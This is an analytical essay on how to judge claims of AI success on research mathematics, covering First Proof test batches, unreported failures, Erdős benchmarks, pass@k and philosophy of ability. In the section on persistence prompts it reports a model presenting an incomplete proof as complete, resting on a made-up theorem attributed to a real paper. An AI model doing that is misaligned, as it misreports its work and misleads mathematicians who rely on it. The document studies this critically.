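Aletheia has a built-in checking stage, and neither version returned a solution to four of the ten problems. The two versions returned 12 solutions in total, and experts judged nine of them correct, counting the disputed one. That is a much better rate than the two in ten from the organisers' own tests, though the models also differed.

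Some bad proofs still passed, including Version A's proof for problem 7. After the proof went through Version A's internal verifier, Gemini 3 Deep Think reviewed it separately, marked it as fixable and revised it, but the fatal step remained. That step used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a space's overall shape, without establishing the finiteness conditions the rule requires.

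*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used the same flawed proof to test a checking agent built on GPT-5.4. Without guidance, the agent was likely to object to a harmless convention or to a later error and miss the real one. The researchers therefore cut the text to its first argument and stated the convention explicitly. Any error the agent then found was partly due to their guidance, since they had told it where to look.

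A fresh call to the same model can catch an error that the first call missed. *Viva La Vida* (2026) follows a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly claimed to have resolved a problem. A separate Gemini call, acting as verifier, found fatal flaws in the argument, and a GPT model also rejected it. The third verifier, Claude, returned only a server error, which the software stored as another rejection. A prover that received all three verdicts could not have distinguished the server error from a judgment about the mathematics.

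### First Proof's second batch

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers ran every test for the second batch themselves, between 28 May and 1 June 2026. Each entry was a program that could call only publicly available models. It received ten problems and had to return its solutions within 24 hours, with no further interaction. Tokens were unlimited, so a program could retry as often as time allowed. Software wrote every message between attempts, but people had designed that software beforehand.

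The problems again came from unpublished research. The people who wrote them first tried them on several models, including GPT-5.5 at high reasoning settings and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten problems the organisers eventually chose.

Four systems took part:

- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with one prompt per problem.
- ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. It also called Gemini and Claude models.
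- The UCLA Moonshot Harness, built on GPT-5.5 Pro.
- Momus, a Princeton harness built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its developers reported that timeouts had corrupted parts of its run.

Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions, which carried random animal names to hide their origin. Two or three referees read each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The top two ratings counted as a pass. A referee could treat a mathematical gap as minor only if they were confident that an expert could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction. The organisers then settled on one verdict per solution.

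| System | Problems passed | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | 7 | 1 | $1,014 |

Together, the systems passed seven of the ten problems, while the best single system, ProofCouncil, passed six. The difference is problem 6, for which ProofCouncil returned nothing because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers. The organisers think it would otherwise probably have passed. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* therefore gives its score as "six or seven".

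Still, no user could have obtained the combined result from the systems alone. Together they returned 39 solutions, and referees had to identify the 17 that passed. On problem 5, ProofCouncil gave a correct and original proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also claimed a complete proof, but it had misquoted a published result. The organisers judged that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error, so a person with both proofs and no referees would not have known which to trust.

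The table also shows how much automatic reprompting added to one model. Per problem, the UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as a single prompt to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and it passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much and passed two problems that the single prompt had failed, spending $712 on one and $313 on the other. It also spent $951 on problem 4, which no system solved. Each system ran only once, so a difference of one or two problems could be luck.

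Even the wording of a question can help. Problem 2 was to prove that a certain number is √3, so the systems were told the answer. Problems 1 and 8 were to determine whether something exists, so the systems also had to work out whether the answer was yes or no. Momus tried to prove the wrong answer on both.

The organisers repeated the test in October with new problems and newer models. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil answered nine of ten correctly for $1,888, and that GPT-6 Astra answered seven for $36. Together, the systems solved all ten, again one more than the best single system. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five models inside ProofCouncil, including the stronger GPT-6 Astra Pro, so ProofCouncil's lead over GPT-6 Astra may not come entirely from retries. GPT-6 Astra also beat ProofCouncil's June score of six for about a ninetieth of ProofCouncil's June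 cost, though on different problems.

### The prompt behind the cycle double cover proof

In July 2026, OpenAI released a proof by its model GPT-5.6 Sol of the cycle double cover conjecture, along with the prompt that led to the proof. The conjecture dates from the 1970s and concerns networks in which no single line is the only link between two parts. It states that every such network has a set of loops that together use each line exactly twice.

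According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the prompt instructed the model to divide the work among up to 64 parallel agents, not to dismiss the problem for being unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours before "even thinking of returning or giving up". If all 64 agents had worked for eight hours, that would have been 512 agent-hours, or about three weeks of work for one agent running continuously.

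One reading is that the prompt only made the model keep working. An instruction to keep going for eight hours could be used for any open problem and contains nothing about networks. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, describes most of the prompt as "scaffolding" to make the model put in the work. Mathematicians often find that models respond to open problems by citing past failures instead of attempting a solution. If a model stops after a few minutes, its success probability partly measures how soon it stops, and an instruction to continue removes that limit. The proof was short and combined methods that people had already tried.

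Encouragement could also be a kind of mathematical hint. Sutherland also suggests that a reputation for difficulty keeps experts and students away from some problems that have easy solutions. If so, it is useful to know that a problem is worth eight hours, and the prompt gave the model some evidence that this one was.

How much information the encouragement gave the model depends on when OpenAI uses it. If staff send the same words with every open problem, the words carry no information about this one. If they send them only when they suspect a proof is within reach, the words convey that suspicion. Staff may also have tried several versions of the prompt, but choosing the best of 100 would add fewer than seven bits of information. Neither the hint nor the selection comes close to supplying a proof, so the effort reading seems closer to the truth for the mathematics. Choosing the problem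 is a separate human contribution.

Outsiders can argue about this because OpenAI published the prompt. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found prompts for only ten of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release. Adamczewski and Bloom list unclear human guidance among the mathematician Terence Tao's criticisms.

An instruction to persist can also encourage a model to present an incomplete solution as complete. The prompt that OpenAI supplied for First Proof's second batch told ChatGPT 5.5 Pro not to return until it had a complete proof. On problem 4, the model returned a proof that relied on a "quoted theorem" practically identical to the statement it had to prove, and attributed the theorem to a real paper that contains no such result. Abouzaid and colleagues don't test whether the instruction caused this, but ProofCouncil's solution to the same problem included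 a note that it was incomplete. In October, the organisers introduced negative marks for wrong answers so that returning nothing would score better than returning a wrong answer.

Extra effort helps only if the model is capable enough to use it. Humanize, one of the October entrants, was a harness running the open-weight model Kimi K3 under the same 24-hour limit as the others. Its run cost about $2,000, more than ProofCouncil's, and First Proof reports that every solution it submitted contained major errors.

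## Unreported failures and the choice of problems

Someone who wants a success can also move on to another problem after each failure. Suppose a company gives its model 1,000 open problems, makes one attempt at each, and announces whatever the model solves. If the model has a 1% chance of solving each problem, the company should expect ten solutions, and the chance of fewer than five is only about 3%. The company would truthfully announce that its model had solved ten problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years, each on the first attempt, without mentioning the 990 that the model failed to solve.

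A second company might try 12 problems, solve 10 and publish the same announcement. Readers can't tell the two cases apart unless they know which problems each company tried, or at least how many.

Rerunning the ten announced problems would help too. The first company's model would probably solve none of them again, because ten attempts with a 1% chance of success each would all fail 90% of the time. In practice, success probabilities vary between problems, and the announced problems tend to be those that suit the model best. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving each of ten problems and a 0.5% chance of solving each of the other 990. One attempt at each problem would again produce about ten solutions, five from each group. A second attempt at those ten would solve two or three.

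Failures can also go unreported without anyone hiding them. If 200 people each make one attempt at a conjecture for which p is 0.5%, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Anyone who succeeds will truthfully report a proof on the first attempt, and the others will have nothing to post. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that nobody can fully count the attempts on well-known open problems, since both hobbyists and mathematicians can try them.

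Unpublished failures are dangerous in medicine because the published successes may be false. A Lean proof stays valid however many attempts failed before it, so omitting the failures mainly distorts the success rate. For proofs written in prose, omitting them also makes the results less trustworthy.

### Tao's criticism

Most of the public evidence about AI and research mathematics has this weakness, according to *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. Tao writes that "successes are announced and failures are not". Announcements also often omit the number of attempts, the computing used, the amount of human help, and how close earlier literature had come to a solution. Tao cites First Proof as an independent assessment under controlled conditions.

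Tao also gives a template for claims about AI in mathematics: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Each "some" is a blank, and people who disagree about AI may have filled the blanks in differently. Someone who announces ten solved problems names the tool and the tasks, but may leave out the expense, the supervision and the success rate.

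None of this is an argument that the models are weak. Tao devotes most of the essay to what mathematicians should value if AI tools do become good at research.

### The record on Erdős problems in January 2026

Thomas Bloom's website collects 1,217 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They became a popular target for AI because they are easy to find and many can be stated briefly. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*, which excerpts a TechCrunch report from January 2026, reports that 15 had moved from "open" to "solved" since Christmas, 11 of them with credit to AI.

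The same month, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven tracked AI attempts on these problems. The success rate was 1 to 2%, and the successes were concentrated among the easier problems. If that rate applied to the 11 solutions, they took between 550 and 1,100 attempts. The rate describes the models of January 2026 and is far out of date as a measure of what models can do. It may have been too high even then, because the database couldn't include failures that nobody recorded.

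According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems written in Lean. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%.

The number of successes is harder to determine here than the number of attempts. The collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants, so the nine statements came from seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. A fifth is the question whose answer depends on the definition of density. The last two remain open because the agent settled only two of the three parts of one and a variant of the other. "Nine Erdős statements" and "four Erdős problems" both accurately describe the result.

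Erdős problems also vary in difficulty, which is partly why Bloom has objected to using the whole website as a benchmark. Many of the problems that AI solved were obscure, had been forgotten by mathematicians until the website revived them, and required only small changes to well-known methods. A few were famous, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. Solving 2% of a list made up mostly of neglected problems is therefore quite different from solving 2% of the famous ones.

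### OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its next major model, Astra, had found new results on ten problems, including the densest packing of spheres in high dimensions and a central question in group theory. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that none of the problems had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade. In the announcement, which came with Lean proofs and a cost, OpenAI called the ten "a selection" but didn't say how many problems it had tried.

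OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company "did try other major problems without success" and had not spent much on each one (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). He didn't say how many. Three weeks later, *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on the mathematician Frank Calegari's blog, repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems". Calegari didn't know how close the source was to the work but found the figure plausible. If it is right, OpenAI solved about 2% of the problems it tried.

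Readers also disagreed about the cost. OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at the prices of an existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, understood this as up to $2,000 per problem. A Forbes report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* gave it as the price of all ten. OpenAI's wording better fits a total for all ten, which averages about $200 per result.

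On either reading, the figure covers the tokens that led to solutions. Willison noted that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent money on and failed to solve. If the rumour of 500 problems is true and a failure cost as much as a success, then at $200 per problem OpenAI would have spent $100,000, or $10,000 for each result it announced. On Willison's reading, each result would have cost up to $100,000.

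### When a second model tries the announced problems

Soon after the August announcement, the mathematician Levent Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable. Alpöge used a generic prompt without internet access and reported solutions to five within 24 hours. Some commentators concluded that Astra was not much of an advance. One complained that OpenAI had not run an older model on the same problems as a control.

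The ten problems are a poor basis for comparing the two models, because each was listed only after Astra had solved it. Astra therefore scores 100% on the list, and any other model can only match it or do worse. Suppose two equally good models each have p = 50% on 20 of a company's 500 problems and no chance on the other 480. If the first model attempts each problem once, it will solve about ten. The second model, given one attempt at each of those ten, would solve about five and look half as good. It would also solve about five of the ten solvable problems that the first model missed, but it would not be tested on those because they are not on the list.

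We might thus expect Alpöge's result from a model as good as Astra, but also from a weaker model given several attempts per problem. Unlike OpenAI, Alpöge knew beforehand that all ten problems were within an AI system's reach. If OpenAI really did try 500 problems, Alpöge avoided 490 failures this way. A fair control would have been to run the older model on every problem OpenAI tried, with the same budget, and count both models' successes. thezvi argues that OpenAI should at least have tried Sol with a similar budget.

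### The 372 results of October 2026

OpenAI's release of 6 October was more informative. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The release covered 372 of them, or about 9.3%.

The rate depends on what counts as a result. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI included results that "either resolve or make substantial progress on" an open problem. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The rate falls to 5.9% if we count only the full solutions, about 234 problems. Leech and colleagues also found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, about 156 problems, or 3.9% of the attempted set.

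The 216 results without complete Lean proofs were checked in other ways, and OpenAI wrote in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). If the model wrote a plausible but wrong proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems it didn't solve, and OpenAI's checks missed 1% of those proofs, about 36 of the 216 results would be wrong. The model may often have reported failure instead, which would make the number smaller.

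According to OpenAI, almost all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. The most celebrated result was an exception. It rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they could lie, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing than the average, which was three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

Each successful run used a single prompt to a single agent, but OpenAI may have sent that prompt more than once. If it made one attempt at each problem, 9.3% is the pass@1 rate. If it made three attempts at each and counted any success, 9.3% is the pass@3 rate, and the pass@1 rate could be anywhere from 3.1% (if no problem was solved more than once) to 9.3% (if the same problems were solved every time).

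The average computing time also leaves out failures. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours of ChatGPT Pro use corresponds to $100 to $1,000. If each failure used as much computing as each success, the cost per result, including failures, was about $1,100 to $11,000.

The 9.3% rate also depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, so it isn't the chance that the model will solve a problem a mathematician brings to it. OpenAI may have favoured problems that looked approachable or taken whole lists without screening them, and the total doesn't show how the problems were chosen. Leech and colleagues compare the rate with 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but a fall from 45% to 9.3% wouldn't mean the model had got worse if the second set of problems was harder.

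A list of problems made by outsiders can partly avoid this. Leech and colleagues count 90 results for problems on a list of what AI models consider the top 500 open problems in mathematics. If someone compiled that list without knowing OpenAI's results, the model solved or advanced at least 18% of its problems, whatever else the company tried. This is double the overall rate, so the successes were not confined to neglected problems.

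Even with these gaps, 9.3% is a much more useful number than the August release provided. It rules out the possibility that OpenAI searched tens of thousands of problems to find a few hundred easy ones. A better measurement would require choosing the problems, the budget and the number of attempts before running the model.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI and Bloom did this in FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark published on 1 September 2026. Bloom picked 65 of the 652 Erdős problems still open, choosing those that seemed the most interesting and difficult and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. These became 68 conjectures in Lean. Three of the conjectures cover the problem of how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that any two points at distance one have different colours. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate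 conjecture.

To score, a model had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, and the proof had to pass Comparator. The model had Lean, other mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access. It could write notes to itself and delegate work to copies of itself. Each model made one attempt at each conjecture, without human help and with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

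Epoch AI tested three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1). Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

Astra disproved problem 74 for $218 in 15 hours. The problem concerns infinite networks in which any finite piece can be coloured with two colours once a few lines are removed. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of lines to remove grows with the size of the piece. Astra showed that if that number grows slowly enough, three colours are always enough. The other success was a proof of problem 126, about how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs of numbers from a set, which cost $247 and took 16 hours.

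A third success, a disproof of problem 1, didn't count because it had cost $405, more than the $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness charged for its tokens at Sol's rates. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that the harness stopped at $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs afterwards and counted only solutions found for $300 or less. They acknowledge that this correction is imperfect, because the model could see its remaining budget while it worked. When it had spent $300 at the real prices, the display still showed about $140 left, and a model with an accurate display might have worked differently.

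### How the list affects the scores

Choosing the problems in advance removes reporting bias, but the choice still affects the scores. Bloom calls the choice personal and subjective. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Bloom thinks one new insight could solve all seven, though that would be surprising. Solving them would raise a model's score by about ten percentage points.

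A list of open problems also leaves out the problems AI has already solved. People had been trying GPT-5.5 and the other public models on Erdős problems for months, so any problem that one of them could readily solve had probably left the list before September. Astra's August results had also settled problems 146 and 183, which Bloom names among the famous problems solved by AI. If both had stayed on the list and Astra had solved them again within the budget, it would have scored four out of 70, or nearly 6%. So the benchmark measures a model's ability to add to the problems already solved, which is harder than solving famous problems in general.

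Requiring a Lean proof lowers the scores further. The AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages in prose, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. OpenAI's October figure of 9.3% includes results without Lean proofs, so it would not be comparable with Astra's 3% here even if the model and problems were the same.

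A score of zero from single attempts is also weak evidence. If Sol had a 50% chance of solving each of problems 74 and 126 and no chance of solving the rest, it would still score zero a quarter of the time.

### One model at 3% and 7%

Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and changes to the harness. They did this because a solution would interest mathematicians however they obtained it, and they report the attempts separately from the benchmark score. Including the original run, Astra resolved five conjectures at least once:

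| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is probably the oldest Erdős problem that was still open. Erdős traced it to 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n.

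Adamczewski and Bloom also made two to five attempts at each of 56 other conjectures, and all 172 attempts failed. The remaining seven conjectures had at most one completed attempt.

Astra therefore solved 3% of the conjectures (two of 68) or 7% (five of 68). Either number would be accurate in a headline. With the larger budget that the first run actually had, Astra solved three of 68, or 4%.

The costs in the table suggest that larger attempts, and not just retries, raised the score from 3% to 7%. Every success on problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so if we apply the $300 limit to all the attempts, Astra still solves only problems 74 and 126 and its score stays at 3%. Retries gave the model several chances at the longer attempts that the extra solutions needed. This isn't conclusive, because a model told it had only $300 might have reached a solution for less.

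The cost per solved problem varies far more than the score:

| What the cost includes | Total cost | Problems solved | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cheapest success on each problem | $1,586 | 5 | $317 |
| The benchmark run | about $20,000 | 2 | about $10,000 |
| All attempts | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |

An announcement modelled on OpenAI's August release could have said that Astra resolved five major conjectures for under $1,600. All the attempts, including the failures, cost $220,000, about 140 times as much. Little of that went on solving problems 74 and 126 again, since all 14 successful attempts together cost $4,566, about 2% of the total.

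The figure of $20,265 for the benchmark run appears to understate the actual spending. It counts 66 failures at $300 each, plus the two successes. But the failures cost $545 to $572 each, so the run must have cost about $36,000 to $38,000. The run also disproved problem 1, so it solved three problems at about $12,000 to $13,000 each.

### What three failures say about one conjecture

The repeated attempts give some information about p, the success probability, on each conjecture. Six successes in six attempts at problem 74 mean that p is probably above 61%, by the same 5% standard used for the upper bound after a run of failures. For problem 126, with four successes in four attempts, p is probably above 47%. For problems 548 and 571, one success in three attempts is compatible with any p from about 1% to 91%. These figures assume that all attempts at a problem had the same conditions, but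 the budgets and the harness varied.

Astra made about three attempts at each of the 56 conjectures it never resolved. If it had a 63% chance of solving a conjecture on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row 5% of the time. The failures are therefore weak evidence about any one of these conjectures, and they don't rule out that Astra would solve it on more than half of its attempts.

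The failures are more informative about the whole set, because it is very unlikely that many conjectures with a high p would all fail three times. Three attempts solve a conjecture with p = 1/3 at least once 70% of the time. Astra solved three conjectures on some attempts and failed on others. If their p was around one third, there is probably about one more like them among the 56. If it was around 10%, three attempts would solve only 27% of such conjectures, and there would be about eight more.

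More attempts could narrow this down, and Adamczewski and Bloom would like someone to measure how the number of solutions grows with the number of attempts and the budget for each. At the average cost so far, somewhat over $1,000 per attempt, ten more attempts at each of the 56 problems would cost about $600,000. Newer models may make the question moot before anyone funds those attempts. Epoch AI plans to keep running new models on the benchmark. Because the five solutions are now public, it proposes to drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all the models on the rest.

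## Whether a rare success shows an ability

GPT-6 Astra proved Erdős problem 548 in one of its three attempts. Suppose a weaker model would prove it once in 1,000 attempts. Both can produce a valid proof, but many people would hesitate to say the weaker model is able to prove the theorem. Philosophers have long argued about similar cases, often with examples from sport.

### The unskilled darts player

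The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses a 1975 example from Anthony Kenny, in which a "hopeless darts player" hits the bull's-eye once in a lifetime. Kenny holds that the player lacks the ability to hit it, because he can't do it again. If Kenny is right, doing something once doesn't imply being able to do it.

Alfred Mele points out that "able" also has a weaker, "simple" sense, in which anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. An "intentional" ability requires some control over the result. A model that has proved a theorem was able to prove it in the simple sense, so any dispute must be about whether it had the intentional ability.

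Kenny also describes someone who can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but can't pick a red one or a black one on request. Similarly, if a model has a 1% chance of proving each of 1,000 theorems, it will almost certainly prove at least one if it tries each once. A user can then rely on the model to prove some theorem on the list, but not a particular one that the user names.

Many philosophers distinguish general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player without a racquet has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to do it now. First Proof's organisers made a similar judgment when they said ProofCouncil would probably have passed problem 6 without the server errors.

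On Romy Jaster's "success view", an agent has the ability to do something if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do it. The darts player fails this test. Whether a model passes depends on what counts as one situation. If p is 0.1% and a situation is a single attempt, the model succeeds in one situation out of 1,000. If a situation is a search of up to 5,000 attempts, with Lean checking each one, it succeeds in 99.3% of them.

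People use "can" in two reasonable ways, and much of the disagreement about rare successes comes from switching between them. Someone who asks whether a person can hit a bull's-eye usually means within a few throws. But a mathematician who asks whether a model can prove a theorem may not care how many attempts fail first.

### An account of ability for models

The encyclopedia reserves the word "ability" for agents, which may exclude language models. Some philosophers have therefore proposed an account of capability for machine-learning models that doesn't depend on whether the models are agents. They adapt the traditional idea that a person can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried, replacing trying with a condition on what best explains the model's output. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at examples of the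 task whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task.

The background conditions include the prompt, the sampling temperature and the software around the model. The word "reliably" rules out flukes, such as a right answer from a program that picks every token at random. The clause about explanation rules out other coincidences. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model isn't adding. Changing the input can reveal this. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, while replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not.

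We can apply this account to a model that found a proof once in 1,000 samples. If all 999 failures were genuine attempts, the model was not reliable, so it lacked the ability under those conditions. But some outputs may only have cited past failures, which don't count as attempts on this account. If 990 outputs did that, the model succeeded in one of ten genuine attempts. If 998 did, it succeeded in one of two, but two attempts are too few to show reliability.

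The account requires only that some suitable background conditions exist. One success in 1,000 can't show that they do, but it is a reason to look for them, since a different prompt might lead the model to the same argument half the time. It is harder to decide whether the search can count as a background condition. If it can, the model is reliable when given Lean and 5,000 attempts. The account's proponents say that when the software around a model becomes complex enough, we should treat the combination as a new model. They give no exact threshold, so the account leaves open whether the ability belongs to the model or to the combination.

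### Why a long proof differs from a lucky throw

The inner bull's-eye covers about 1/700 of the scoring area of a standard dartboard, so darts that land at random within the scoring area will hit the bull's-eye about once in 700 throws. If a player hits it once in 1,000 throws, we have no reason to think they can aim.

Suppose a proof needs ten tactics in the right order, and each step offers 50 plausible tactics. Random choices would produce the proof about once in 10^17 attempts. A model that finds it once in 1,000 attempts succeeds about 10^14 times as often. It would achieve that rate by choosing the right tactic half the time at each step, compared with 2% for random choice. The model therefore has considerable skill at the individual steps, even though it nearly always makes at least one mistake.

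A theorem usually has more than one proof, which makes success by luck more likely. But even if a theorem had a billion different ten-step proofs, choosing steps at random would find one only about once in 100 million attempts. Real tactics also often need the name of an earlier result, which adds many more wrong options.

The argument is much weaker for short proofs. If one tactic out of 50 completes the proof, random choice succeeds 2% of the time, and a model with p = 0.1% does worse than chance. A fair comparison would give a simple program the same number of attempts as the model. Even a long proof may come from memory if the model saw it, or something close to it, in training. Changing the theorem slightly can help detect this.

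Neither the darts player nor the model can reliably repeat the success. The player needed no skill to make the hit, but luck alone almost certainly couldn't have produced the model's proof. A rare success on a hard theorem can therefore show mathematical competence without showing that the model can prove the theorem on request.

### Reinforcement learning and the crossing curves

Researchers who study how training improves reasoning disagree about the same issue. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each training problem and a program checks them. The training then makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. This greatly improves scores when the model gets one attempt at each problem. The training could be teaching the model new ways to reason, or helping it solve more often the problems it already solved occasionally.

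In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to try to separate these possibilities. They counted a problem as within a model's reasoning boundary if any of k attempts solved it, and compared models before and after reinforcement learning.

| Task | Models before reinforcement learning | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | six, from school word problems to the AIME competition |
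| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The trained models were ahead at k = 1 on every type of task. As k grew, the original models caught up, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts, and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the original 32B model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Some comparisons went up to k = 1,024.

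A made-up example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of 60 problems in a set of 100, and no chance of solving the other 40. Training raises that chance to 50% on 40 of the 60 problems but reduces it to practically zero on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the original model solves about one problem and the trained model about 20. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model solves nearly all 60 and the trained model about 40.

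Yue and colleagues saw this happen during training. In one experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On AIME, the original model could solve almost every problem that a trained model could. The original model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's answers, although this test used only two problems. They concluded that current methods mostly make a model find its existing solutions more often. But the distilled model they tested, which was trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, scored clearly higher than its original at every k.

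The word "boundary" suggests a sharper limit than these results can show. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would also reach a correct solution at an astronomically large k. They answer that the original models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is feasible in practice. This standard is sensible, but it makes the boundary depend on how many attempts are allowed. A problem whose p drops from 1% to 0.01% probably falls outside the boundary at k = 1,024, although its p is still above zero.

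Most people would say that a darts player who practises until half their throws hit the bull's-eye has gained an ability. By the pass@1,000 standard, the player has gained no ability, because a thousand throws before the practice would probably have included a hit. Yue and colleagues provide good evidence about where a trained model's solutions come from. But their results don't show that the model gained no ability in Jaster's sense, since a rise in p from 2% to 50% may itself be the gain in ability.

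### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

One reply is that the original models often reached correct answers through invalid reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced CoT-Pass@k to test this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. The measure requires both a correct answer and a valid chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning before the answer.

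Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, for k up to 1,024. With ordinary pass@k, the curves crossed again. With CoT-Pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, where the original model soon found correct solutions. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

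Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding right answers can improve reasoning that nobody checks. Suppose good reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and bad reasoning 10% of the time. If a fifth of the attempts use good reasoning, the average success rate is 26%. The training compares each attempt with this average, so good reasoning gets a positive signal on average and bad reasoning a negative one. They acknowledge that the effect can reverse if a bad habit happens to produce right answers.

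Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing, so they read the solutions to AIME problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. With one ambiguous case left out, the original model had at least one valid solution to five of six such problems, and the trained model to four of six. These numbers are small, but they suggest that many of the rare successes were not guesses. The original models also overtook the trained ones on code, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

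CoT-Pass@k needs a judge to read the reasoning, because nobody can check hundreds of thousands of solutions by hand. Wen and colleagues used a small language model and checked some of its verdicts themselves. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo tested that judge and two larger ones in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (September 2026). They took 720 solutions with correct answers and edited copies of them in several ways. The table gives the share each judge accepted.

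| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong final answer | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer used throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

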